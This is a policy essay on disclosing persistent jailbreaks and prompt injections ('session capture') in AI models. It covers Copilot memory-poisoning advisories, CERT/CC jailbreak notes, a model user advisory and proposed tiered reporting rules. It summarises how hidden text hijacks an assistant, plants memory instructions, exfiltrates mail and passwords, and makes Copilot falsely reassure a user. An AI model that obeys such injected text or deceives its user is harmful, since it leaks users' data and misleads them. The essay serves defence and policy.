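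Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give businesses that build on them enough documentation to understand the models' capabilities and limitations, and to keep it up to date. A tendency to keep complying after one jailbreak is arguably a limitation. But the Act's list of minimum contents, which includes intended tasks, usage policies and input formats, doesn't mention jailbreaks or safety test results. The article also sets no deadline for telling these businesses about a new flaw. Companies that only use a finished assistant aren't entitled to this documentation.

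Consumer protection law mainly limits what a developer can claim. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits statements and omissions that are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something material. EU law prohibits leaving out material information that an average consumer needs for an informed decision. Suppose a developer advertises its assistant as safe to connect to a private inbox while knowing of an unfixed way to take it over. The advertisement could be misleading even if nobody has attacked a customer. But these laws set no timetable for warnings, and a regulator usually acts only after the advertisement has run.

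A general disclaimer would give the developer some protection. For example, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Fable 5 is back worldwide after a two-week government ban* reports Anthropic's admission that full resistance to jailbreaks is "probably impossible". A customer who read that could hardly expect perfection, but would still know nothing about any specific flaw in a product.

### System cards and public notes on jailbreaks

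A system card is a developer's description of a model's tests and risks, usually published at release. The cards for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 are quite candid about jailbreaks, and both include unflattering results from the UK AI Security Institute.

This information helps a deployer decide whether to give a model access to live systems. But a system card mainly describes the model at launch, so it is a poor way to warn anyone about a later discovery. It also contains nothing an ordinary user can act on. Both cards deal mostly with misuse.

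Anthropic's announcement in July, when Fable 5 returned, was closer to an advisory. It covered the jailbreak, the fix and the fix's side effects on harmless coding requests, which probably mattered more to most customers than the jailbreak did. But it left out how long the jailbreak's effect lasted.

Independent coordinators have published notices about jailbreaks too. CERT Coordination Center's *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025) describes a jailbreak that set the conversation in a historical period. Later prompts could move to prohibited subjects if they stayed in that period, so the jailbreak's effect carried forward to some extent. During CERT/CC's tests, ChatGPT removed a prompt for violating its policies and then answered it anyway. CERT/CC notified OpenAI on December 16, 2024, and published the note 45 days later, on January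 30, 2025.

A second note, CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), covers two jailbreaks that worked with almost the same wording on several companies' chatbots. One affected eight services and the other seven. One of them let the attacker switch back and forth between ordinary and prohibited questions. Of the note's seven vendor entries, only DeepSeek's includes a statement. DeepSeek considered the problem a traditional jailbreak, not an architectural vulnerability.

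Neither note gives users advice, which is reasonable for misuse, but the notes are less satisfactory for deployers. Cullen, who wrote both for CERT/CC, explains in a machine-readable version that such notes primarily identify vendors, not products. A company with a Claude model inside its own software could not tell from the second note whether that software was vulnerable. Cullen reported in that note that various vendors had changed their services, but did not say which ones.

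According to Carnegie Mellon University, CERT/CC hopes that notes based on FLARE-AI reports will reach both users and businesses that integrate a model. To be useful when one jailbreak can take over a whole session, the notes would need to list the affected versions and how long the effect lasts.

### The Copilot advisory of August 2026

The security company Varonis reported flaws in the consumer version of Microsoft's Copilot in December 2025. Microsoft released the fixes about eight months later, on August 18, 2026, and both companies published that day. According to Varonis' *CoSnitch* (2026), clicking one link was enough to make Copilot run an attacker's prompt, which could search connected accounts and send out what it found. Separately, a web page that a user asked Copilot to summarise could write an attacker's instructions into Copilot's memory, where they would affect every later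 conversation.

Microsoft's notice was Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-24301 Microsoft Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. The table compares it with the finders' account.

| What a user might ask | Microsoft's advisory | Varonis's account |
|---|---|---|
| Which product? | Copilot Web | Copilot Personal |
| How serious is it? | Critical, with a CVSS score of 8.8 | Each flaw is a serious risk on its own |
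| What could an attacker reach? | Not specified | Connected email, files and calendars, past chats and saved memories |
| Does it outlast the session? | Not mentioned | Yes, until the user deletes the planted memory |
| Has anyone exploited it? | No | No evidence of it |
| What should users do? | Nothing | Be careful with links, connect few apps and report odd behaviour |

The most important omission from Microsoft's advisory is memory. Varonis found that an instruction planted there would survive a password change and even setting up the device again, which are the first things many people would try. The advisory does not mention this, explain how to inspect the memory, or say whether the fix removed instructions already there. It also gives no dates for when the flaw was present. Varonis left memory out of its own list of steps for users too, although it explained elsewhere that only the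 user could delete a planted entry.

Microsoft has a reasonable defence. Companies often fix flaws in online services without telling anyone, and Microsoft published this one only for transparency. If nobody exploited the flaw, there were no planted memories to delete. Varonis also sells security products, so it has a commercial reason to make the threat sound dramatic.

But it may be hard to show that nobody exploited a flaw of this kind. Varonis writes that a change to Copilot's memory leaves no log entry that security tools would flag. Microsoft (2026) warned in June that attacks on AI memory are harder to investigate because their effects appear outside the original context. Microsoft may have internal records that outsiders can't see. If it had searched stored memories and found nothing suspicious, it could have answered the question by saying so in one sentence.

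Other organisations supplied the missing advice. Sri Lanka CERT's *Microsoft Copilot Personal One-Click Data Exfiltration Vulnerability (CoSnitch)* recommended checking Copilot's memory periodically and removing suspicious instructions. The United Nations University suggested a monthly check. Few Copilot users are likely to look to either organisation for security advice. More people may have seen press coverage such as TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot by continually asking it questions*, which reported that Microsoft had fixed the flaw on its own servers.

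Microsoft probably had no legal duty to tell users more. The Cyber Resilience Act's duty to inform users began 24 days later, the affected product was a website, and there was no known attack.

Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version for businesses, had the same problem earlier. Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON* describes flaws first reported in October 2025. Hidden text in a document could plant a memory that made Copilot leak passwords in later conversations until someone removed the memory by hand. Microsoft reported the memory flaw fixed on December 6 and fixed the main route for leaking data on March 5, 2026.

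The public record, MITRE's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), appeared on March 19, more than three months after the memory fix. It lists no version numbers. The copy in GCVE, another vulnerability database, is titled *CVE-2026-24299* and describes the flaw in one sentence, as a command injection that lets an attacker disclose information. A business reading this description would have had no reason to inspect anyone's saved memories. It would also have had trouble reconstructing what happened, because memory changes did not appear in Microsoft's audit logs, according to the company's documentation in April.

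The statement that customers don't need to do anything seems to be standard text, since the same wording appears in the Microsoft Security Response Center's *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* and *CVE-2026-26164 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*. It answers the usual question about a software flaw, whether the customer has to install a patch. When an attacker has taken over an assistant, the customer also needs to know whether the attack left anything behind.

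### A model advisory

A better notice can be short. The example below is for an invented assistant called Harbor and follows the accountant's case. The developer learned of the attack on March 8, 2027, and released a classifier on March 15.

> **Hidden text can take over Harbor and change its memory (published March 15, 2027).** Text hidden in a document, email or web page can make Harbor follow an outsider's instructions. Harbor may then search your connected accounts and send messages. We know of one customer this has happened to. The problem affects people who used Harbor for Windows or Mac (versions 4.0 to 4.6) or the Harbor browser extension between January 12 and March 15, with email or files connected. We are still testing the phone app. The takeover usually lasts for the rest of the conversation. In 14 of 20 tests, Harbor was still following the hidden instructions 20 requests later.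 It can also continue in new conversations, because Harbor may have saved the instructions to its memory, which it reads each time. Changing your password does not remove them. First, close any conversation you started before March 15, and do not return to it. Disconnect your email and files, both in Harbor's settings and in your email or file service. Save a copy of Harbor's memory page, then delete anything you do not recognise, or clear the whole memory if you are unsure. Check your sent mail and Harbor's activity log for anything you did not ask for. On a work account, tell your security team. Then reconnect only the accounts you need. Do not ask Harbor whether it is affected, because its answer may be wrong. Our new filter blocked the attack in 297 of 300 tests, but reworded versions may still work, and the filter does not remove memories that Harbor saved before March 15. We have emailed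 everyone whose records show signs of this attack, but our records go back only to February 13, so please check your account even if you have not heard from us. We will update this notice by March 22.

Users could be told to disconnect the email account before opening a new conversation to look for planted memories, because the attacker might otherwise get another chance to use it. They could also be told to save a copy before deleting anything, since that copy may be the only evidence if the product does not log changes to its memory.

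The warning about asking the assistant is based on Varonis's tests, in which a planted memory made Copilot tell the user that a known vulnerability posed no risk. For the same reason, the notice should appear in the app's interface or arrive by email, not as one of the assistant's answers. Scammers would probably imitate these emails, so real ones should ask users to open their settings themselves instead of following a link.

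A developer should contact a known victim without waiting for the fix. It could have told the accountant's employer on March 8 that someone had read the mailbox, without explaining how the attack worked. The public notice can follow a week later, because an earlier one might help other attackers more than it helps customers.

Deployers would need a longer version with model identifiers, the exact period of exposure and signs to look for in their logs. They would also benefit from a machine-readable copy, which the Cyber Resilience Act encourages where appropriate. Microsoft already publishes its advisories this way, so a company's software can automatically check them against the products the company uses. The format allows free-text notes, so a vendor could add how long the effect lasts without waiting for a new standard.

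### What to leave out

The model advisory does not include the hidden text, explain how it got past the safeguards or describe what the new filter looks for. Any of these details would help someone write a version of the attack that still works. This matters more for AI models than for ordinary software, because fixes for AI models are usually incomplete. The advisory also leaves out the names of the customer and of any other developers whose assistants have the same weakness and who have not yet had time to respond.

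Users and attackers mostly need different details. A user who doesn't know that the effect can survive a new conversation may start a new chat and assume the problem is over. Disclosing this would also tell attackers something, but they could find it out with a few tests.

In the Copilot cases, Microsoft told users very little, while both finders published working examples of their prompts after the fixes. Detailed write-ups help other researchers and put pressure on vendors, so there is a case for publishing them. But they are a bad substitute for an advisory, because a worried user has to read through the attack to find out what to check.

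If the method is kept secret, deployers cannot test whether their own products are vulnerable. A developer could give verified deployers a test document containing a harmless instruction, such as telling the assistant to print a particular word. The document would still reveal the technique, so the developer would have to limit who received it, and some copies would probably leak.

### Whether users would act on a notice

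One objection to these notices is that most users can't do anything with them. This is often true when a notice is about misuse, or about a prompt injection that the developer has fully blocked and that left nothing behind.

The user may be the only person who can recognise a planted memory. A developer that finds a note reading "prefers to share invoices with this address" can't always tell whether the user or an attacker put it there. The user may also be the only person who knows whether they wanted the assistant to send a particular email.

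Still, the developer should do as much of the work as it can. It could remove memories that match a known attack, disconnect accounts until the user approves them again, and show the user what it changed. The user would then have to review a few entries instead of following five steps. Relying on everyone to check their memory settings each month seems unrealistic. Varonis believes most users never delete memories and many don't know the feature exists, although it gives no figures.

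The other objection, a serious one, is that people who receive too many warnings learn to ignore them. Fable 5 already shows a message whenever its classifiers block a request, and someone who sees it several times while debugging harmless code may well stop reading it. A notice that an outsider has taken over the session should therefore look very different from that message.

The number of irrelevant warnings depends mainly on who receives them. Suppose an assistant has two million users and an attacker has captured 400 sessions, each belonging to a different user. If the developer emails everyone, only 1 recipient in 5,000 is a victim. Now suppose the developer uses its records to identify 8,000 users whose assistant changed its memory just after reading an outside document, and 360 of the 400 victims are among them. If it emails only those 8,000 users, about 1 recipient in 22 is a victim.

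The targeted email would miss 40 victims, so the developer should also publish an advisory. An entry in a public database doesn't interrupt anyone, and security teams can filter it by product. Emails and in-app alerts are better reserved for people who need to act or whose data may have leaked. Targeting these messages also gives developers a practical reason to keep good logs, because without them they can only warn everyone or almost nobody.

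It is unclear how people would respond to a notice like the one for Harbor. A developer could find out fairly easily by counting how many recipients opened their memory settings within a week, and by trying different wordings. If only one in ten did so, the notice would still have helped some victims, but the developer would know to do more of the clean-up itself.

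## Designing a duty to disclose session capture

Lawmakers did not write the existing reporting rules with session capture in mind. A rule that covered it would have to specify what triggers a report, how serious the case must be, how soon the report is due, what it contains, who receives it, who else may see it and what the public learns. Four published proposals cover some of these points for jailbreaks or AI incidents in general, but none specifies how to treat a jailbreak with a lasting effect.

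### What should trigger a report

A developer could be required to report a jailbreak when it hears of it, when it reproduces it, when someone uses it maliciously, or when someone is hurt as a result.

The earliest of these triggers is the flaw's existence, which in practice means the arrival of a credible report. This trigger allows a warning before the first attack, which matters most when the developer has no complete fix. But some reports will be mistaken and others fake. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that attackers could abuse a reporting system to distract regulators from real incidents, and that AI agents are getting better at writing convincing false reports.

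Requiring the developer to first reproduce the capture in its own tests filters these out. But the developer then controls when the duty begins, and it could test slowly or give up after a few tries. A rule could require at least 60 attempts within a week, which should usually be enough to reproduce a jailbreak that works 1 time in 20.

Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, exploitation triggers the duty to disclose. A duty with this trigger is the easiest to justify, since keeping a method from the authorities protects nobody once criminals have it. But developers can only report exploitation they have noticed. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not automated monitors, reported 38% of incidents. The study covered operational incidents in general, so the share for jailbreaks could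 be quite different.

Requiring disclosure only after harm occurs produces the fewest reports and the fewest disputes about whether a report is due. However, Arnold and Llerena object that a law limited to mass harm gives the government little information it would not already have. Other high-risk industries routinely collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system for doing this in AI.

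If a jailbreak unlocks very dangerous abilities, it seems best for the duty to disclose to begin once the jailbreak has been reproduced, because the first attack could be catastrophic. For most other jailbreaks, it is probably enough for the duty to begin once they have been exploited.

The rule would also have to define what one report covers. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures as an open problem. A sensible unit is one report per technique, with a running count of the sessions affected. If one technique captures 3,000 sessions, filing 3,000 reports would help nobody, but a single report without the count would hide how far the technique had spread.

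### How serious, how soon and in how much detail

The threshold for disclosure can use a severity score or a list of dangerous abilities. A score combines many facts, and officials can move the cut-off without rewriting the law, but different assessors need to reach similar scores. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on vulnerability disclosure, the US Commerce Department's inspector general found that independent evaluators scored software flaws consistently only 12% of the time. A list leaves less to argue about, although it will miss dangers that its drafters did not foresee.

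*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends starting with a tightly defined set of harms, so that reports are consistent, and reviewing the criteria often. Arnold and Llerena would start with much broader criteria, partly because they have short reports in mind. They would use narrow criteria only for more burdensome reports. Both proposals would let officials change the criteria as they learn.

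A short deadline gives the authorities a chance to act during an attack. The Frontier Model Forum warns that companies will send unreliable reports if they have to explain the root cause before they have found it. Arnold and Llerena suggest sending a simple notice first and the details after the event, which addresses most of this concern. Even a simple notice diverts some attention from the emergency, but probably not much.

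The first notice of a session capture could give the model and version, the subjects unlocked, the number of sessions known to be affected, and whether the developer can limit the damage. The later report should add the two success rates needed to calculate persistence.

It is harder to decide whether the report should contain the jailbreak prompt itself. An authority that has the prompt can check the developer's account, but every extra copy might leak. The developer could instead keep the prompt and let officials run tests on its premises. This is slower and depends on the developer's cooperation, so the authority would need the power to demand a copy if the developer obstructed the tests.

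### Who receives the report and what becomes public

A government authority can help likely targets prepare for an attack, which a developer usually can't do. But it may have few staff who understand AI models, and companies may be less frank with a body that can punish them. An independent coordinator may win the trust of finders and developers more easily, but it can't compel anyone to act. Sending every report to both would increase the risk of a leak, so a rule might send only serious cases to both.

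Confidentiality makes companies more willing to report problems that would embarrass them, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* gives aviation as an example. But it may also leave the information with an office that can't use it. Arnold and Llerena criticise state laws that limit what officials can share about companies' internal use of models, because the federal government would usually lead the response to a national security threat.

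The authority could publish yearly totals, a notice about each serious case, or eventually the technique itself. Totals reveal almost nothing to attackers and let outsiders compare developers. But the comparison can be misleading, because a company that pays well for jailbreaks and tests thoroughly will record more of them than one that ignores reports. The authority should therefore publish any count alongside the amount of testing behind it.

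### Four proposals

CNAS wants the US government to set up a standing process under the Commerce Department's CAISI and the National Security Agency. The two agencies would receive newly reported jailbreaks, reproduce them and their variants, test them on models from across the industry, rate them and authorise public disclosure. They would also meet developers every month to discuss whether attackers or defenders were ahead.

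Recent events support monthly meetings. In January 2026, Anthropic reported that more than 1,700 hours of testing had found no universal jailbreak in its defences. In February, the UK AI Security Institute developed Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which adds random distortion to a batch of harmful prompts until some get through, then improves the attack text while gradually removing the distortion. The attacker can judge whether each change helped by the share of prompts that get through, even without access to the model's internals. A rule based on January's results would soon have been out of date.

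The CNAS process would test session capture independently, and one of its severity axes, "depth", comes close to persistence. But it doesn't require developers to report anything, and it depends on agencies whose roles are unsettled. In July, *Policy Pulse* reported that CAISI had lost its third director in six months. A few weeks earlier, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* had relayed a Financial Times report that CAISI and the NSA would play a crucial role in setting and monitoring standards for new models.

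Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give much of the same work to an independent clearinghouse. It would accept reports all year from people whose identities it had checked, grade them against a common standard, and tell all affected developers and relevant government bodies at the same time. After a limited embargo, it would help finders publish with credit and pay them from a fund the developers supply. It would also publish how often people jailbreak each model, how severe the jailbreaks are and how long fixes take.

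The clearinghouse would affect the finder most, who could report once without giving one company control over the result. Developers would find it much harder to understate a problem. Until the clearinghouse exists, the two authors want independent experts to hear appeals against developers' grades. A developer could overrule an expert only with its leadership's approval, and would have to include the decision in its published figures.

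The clearinghouse would still depend on developers for money and cooperation. Its first notices would go to developers and governments, so a business whose agent was under an outsider's control might not find out until the embargo ended. The clearinghouse would need an exception for session capture so that known victims learn of it immediately.

Arnold and Llerena's proposal is the only one of the four centred on a legal duty. They would require reports of unexpected events, signs of advanced abilities in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and failures of safety or security measures. A jailbreak that took over a session for an hour could qualify as a failure of safety measures even if nobody was hurt. Most reports could be short and some periodic, and agencies would have the power to refine the rules and investigate serious events. The main weakness is that "unexpected" and "safety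 failure" could cover almost any jailbreak until an agency defines them.

In February, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared collections of jailbreaks under their existing voluntary agreement and used the information to improve their safeguards. The Forum plans to try sharing with other frontier developers and to build channels with governments.

Forum members may use shared information only for listed purposes, such as improving safeguards, monitoring and safety tests, and the list doesn't include warning customers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the channel, which would at least let outsiders judge whether it works.

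These proposals could work together. Developers could keep sharing technical details through the Forum, a clearinghouse could handle reports from outsiders, and a government team could test the worst cases. A law would still have to specify when a developer must tell someone outside the industry.

### Whether Gold Eagle covers jailbreaks

The United States already has a clearinghouse, Gold Eagle, but official descriptions of it cover only software flaws. President Trump ordered its creation in June in Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which directs agencies to work voluntarily with industry to find "software vulnerabilities" and distribute patches. In July, the White House (2026) announced the launch of a system for receiving and patching cyber vulnerabilities and did not mention jailbreaks.

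The AI in Gold Eagle is mainly a tool for finding flaws in other software. According to ExecutiveGov's *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting*, the system checks incoming reports and removes duplicates. Reports that meet the requirements for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE, the platform that CERT/CC also uses. Anthropic has made separate commitments to join the clearinghouse and to notify the government of significant jailbreaks.

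Some cases of session capture might still qualify. If hidden text can make an assistant leak its user's files, the vendor can describe this as an ordinary software flaw, as Microsoft did with Copilot. A statute cited in CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program* could also support a broader reading, because it defines a security vulnerability as any attribute of hardware, software, process or procedure that could help defeat a security control. A tendency to obey jailbreaks could fit this definition if the safeguards count as security controls. But the authority CISA cites concerns vulnerabilities relating to critical infrastructure, so the argument is stronger for an electricity company's agent than for a public chatbot.

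A finder who wants to try this route has to choose between two reporting platforms. CERT/CC, which has published notes about jailbreaks, still accepts reports through the older version of VINCE. Since November 17, anyone who wants CISA to act has had to use the newer platform, VINCE-NT, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Vulnerability Reporting Form*.

The government could expand Gold Eagle to cover jailbreaks, which would be quicker than creating another body. But Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that CERT/CC doesn't have enough funded analysts even for the current programme. Without more money, reports could wait weeks or months. Gold Eagle also focuses on distributing patches, which doesn't suit hosted models.

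### Objections to a mandatory rule

The most obvious danger of a reporting rule is that the reports could help attackers. Moussouris calls a central collection of unpatched flaws a "juicy target for adversaries", and a collection of working jailbreaks would be one too. The best protection is to leave the prompts and the dangerous answers out of most reports. A thief would then learn that a weakness exists and roughly what it unlocks, which is still useful but much less so than a working jailbreak. Secrecy has limits, though, because attackers may already know a method that the public has never seen. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that Boko Haram trains members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks.

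Developers also find too many jailbreaks for officials to examine each one. Anthropic expects many minor ones even for its best-defended model. Software vulnerability reports have already outpaced the staff who analyze them. *Policy Pulse* reports that the US National Vulnerability Database had more than 27,000 entries awaiting analysis at the end of 2025, about double the figure 18 months earlier. This is a good reason not to require a separate report for every jailbreak, but developers could report the minor ones as totals. A sudden rise in persistence across hundreds of minor cases might reveal a problem that no single report would show.

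Written records can also become evidence in court. As a sign that developers worry about liability, Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that OpenAI testified for a bill to limit liability for mass harm, then withdrew its support. A rule could bar plaintiffs from using the report itself as evidence of fault but still let them rely on what the developer did or failed to do. If the rule excluded that conduct too, a company could protect itself from liability for a reckless decision by reporting it.

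The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 offers some protection to companies that share information about cyber threats. According to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), from the law firm Wiley Rein, the Act was due to expire on September 30 unless Congress renewed it. It is also unclear whether a jailbreak that produces weapons advice would count as a cyber threat under the Act, so a new rule shouldn't rely on it.

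If the duty to disclose begins when a test succeeds, developers have a reason to test less. Arnold and Llerena would counter this by setting minimum testing requirements and letting companies combine or anonymise some reports. For session capture, the minimum could take little extra work. After each successful jailbreak, the tester would send another 20 requests without a new attack and compare the results with those from sessions that had no jailbreak. Some developers would do only the minimum, but even that would measure more than many current tests do.

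Companies may also fear that an honest report will get their product banned. The suspension of Fable 5 makes this fear reasonable, although no disclosure rule was in place at the time. A rule could require officials to reproduce a jailbreak and give written reasons before restricting a model, except when an attack seems imminent. A determined administration could still use other powers.

The alternative to a general rule may be private agreements with individual companies. According to the Center for AI Safety, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reportedly records that Anthropic agreed to notify the government of malicious activity. Anthropic wants strong regulation that applies equally to all frontier developers. It has a commercial interest in holding its competitors to duties it has already accepted, but the argument for equal treatment is sound.

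Small developers would struggle to staff a reporting desk around the clock. A short form and a coordinator that passed their reports to other companies would help. But a small company can release a dangerous model, so the strictest duties should depend on what the model can do, not the company's revenue.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are a harder problem because the developer can't recall the copies or see the sessions. The developer's duties would have to focus on testing before release and warning the companies that host the model. Governments can also test models before release. The UK institute and CAISI published an assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3 four days before the planned release of its weights, according to *Policy Pulse*. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July, would require large developers to keep the ability to shut down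 their models, which seems difficult for copies on other people's computers.

Session capture matters less for the misuse of open-weight models than for the misuse of hosted ones, because someone who can edit the conversation history or retrain the model to stop refusing has little need for a lasting jailbreak. Prompt injection is still a serious problem, since an outsider can take control of a company's open-weight agent as easily as a hosted one. Warning that company is worthwhile even if the developer can't stop criminals from using the model.

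### An illustrative tiered rule

The rule below is an illustration and does not come from any of the four proposals. It has three levels so that most jailbreaks require very little paperwork.

| Level | What qualifies | First report to the authority |
|---|---|---|
| Routine | Any jailbreak the developer has reproduced that does not meet the tests below | Quarterly totals |
| Prompt | Someone malicious has used the jailbreak against another person or organisation, or it gives useful help with serious crime and yields at least ten answers on average per break-in | 72 hours |
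| Urgent | The jailbreak gives expert-level help with a weapon that could kill many people, or with an attack on critical infrastructure, whether or not anyone has used it | 24 hours |

The deadlines start when the developer reproduces the jailbreak or has reliable evidence that someone has used it. They also start if the developer hasn't made 60 attempts to reproduce the jailbreak within a week of receiving a credible report. Deployers that find evidence of a captured session must tell the developer within 72 hours. The levels don't depend on how secret the technique is, so a developer can't avoid reporting by keeping it quiet.

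Persistence alone changes the reporting level only for moderately serious jailbreaks. Suppose a jailbreak gives useful but not expert help with hacking, and nobody has used it yet. If each success yields one or two answers, the developer includes it in the quarterly totals. If each success yields ten, the developer has 72 hours to report it. Under the earlier formula, ten answers per success means that the model complies with 90% of later requests. The figure of ten is arbitrary, and officials would need data to choose a better one.

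Here is how the rule would apply to three invented cases.

| Who hears | Shop chatbot with harmless output | Coding agent captured by criminals | Weapons help with no fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A count in the next quarterly total | A short notice within 72 hours and a full report within 30 days | A notice within 24 hours, then weekly updates |
| Affected deployers and users | The shop, within 30 days | Each affected company, within 24 hours | Deployers, when new restrictions begin |
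| Other developers | Through routine sharing | Through a coordinator, within 72 hours | Through a coordinator, within 24 hours |
| The public | A number in the yearly statistics | An advisory once a filter works, or after 14 days | A statement without the method once a fix works, or after 90 days |

Suppose a customer gets a shoe shop's chatbot to abandon its instructions and write rude poems for the next 200 messages. The capture is extremely persistent, but the poems don't help anyone commit a crime. The shop would want to know because its name is on the chatbot. Everyone else can learn about it later from the statistics.

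Before recording the case as routine, however, the developer would have to try the technique on a standard set of dangerous requests. The technique that produced the poems might also get answers about malware, and a capture that lasts for 200 messages would then be valuable to a criminal. High persistence makes this test more urgent, even though it doesn't make the poems more harmful.

**A coding agent captured by criminals.** Criminals hide instructions in a public code library. A software company's coding agent reads the library, and the instructions bypass its safeguards. For six hours, the agent searches for passwords and sends them to the criminals. The agent's developer finds the same pattern at 40 other companies.

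The developer has to tell all 41 companies within a day, because the companies can replace their passwords before anyone fixes the model. The developer can notify the authority slightly later, since the authority has less to do at first. The coordinator warns other developers whose agents might read the same library and asks the site hosting the library to remove the text. The 14-day limit on the public advisory is short because the criminals already have the method and other companies may be victims without knowing it.

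Persistence affects the work that follows a report, but not whether the developer has to report, because one stolen password would have been enough to require all these warnings. If the capture lasted for one reply, each company might need to replace only the passwords the agent read in that step. If it lasted six hours, a company should probably replace every password the agent could reach.

The rule would work differently if the criminals had jailbroken their own coding agent and used it to attack 41 companies. The victims would be outside the session, and the developer might be able to identify them only from the agent's logs. The developer would have to warn the companies it could identify and ask the authority to help find the rest. The jailbreak's persistence would also matter more to the attack, because a long break-in is much easier when the agent doesn't need a new jailbreak at every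 step.

A researcher privately reports a jailbreak that makes a model give expert-level help with a biological weapon for the rest of the session. The developer reproduces it but can't block it reliably. There is no sign that anyone else has found it.

The developer has to notify the authority within 24 hours, stating the jailbreak's subject, how persistent it is, which models it affects and how the developer plans to limit access. Under a rule triggered by exploitation or harm, the developer could keep the jailbreak to itself. The notice leaves out the prompt and the answers, and officials with the right clearance test the jailbreak at the developer's premises. Other developers receive, under embargo, enough detail to test their own models. Deployers learn that the model will refuse more biology questions, but not why. Ordinary users get no message, since they have nothing to check and a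 warning might prompt some people to look for the jailbreak.

If the developer has not fixed the weakness after 90 days, it must publish a statement that a serious weakness exists. This is the most debatable part of the rule, because the statement might encourage attackers, but without a deadline the developer and the government could keep the problem secret for years. An independent reviewer could extend the deadline by 30 days at a time, with written reasons.

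Capability decides the level in this case. A jailbreak that produced one complete expert-level answer and then stopped working would need the same urgent report. Persistence does affect what the developer can do while it looks for a fix. Suppose the model complies with 95% of later requests, so that each break-in yields 20 answers on average. If the developer ends every biology session after five exchanges, the average falls to about 4.5:

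(1 − 0.95⁵) / (1 − 0.95) ≈ 4.5

Shorter sessions could force an attacker who needs 20 separate answers to jailbreak the model at least four times, giving the developer more chances to notice. But if the first answer contains everything the attacker needs, shortening sessions doesn't help, and the developer may have to block the whole subject or take the model offline.
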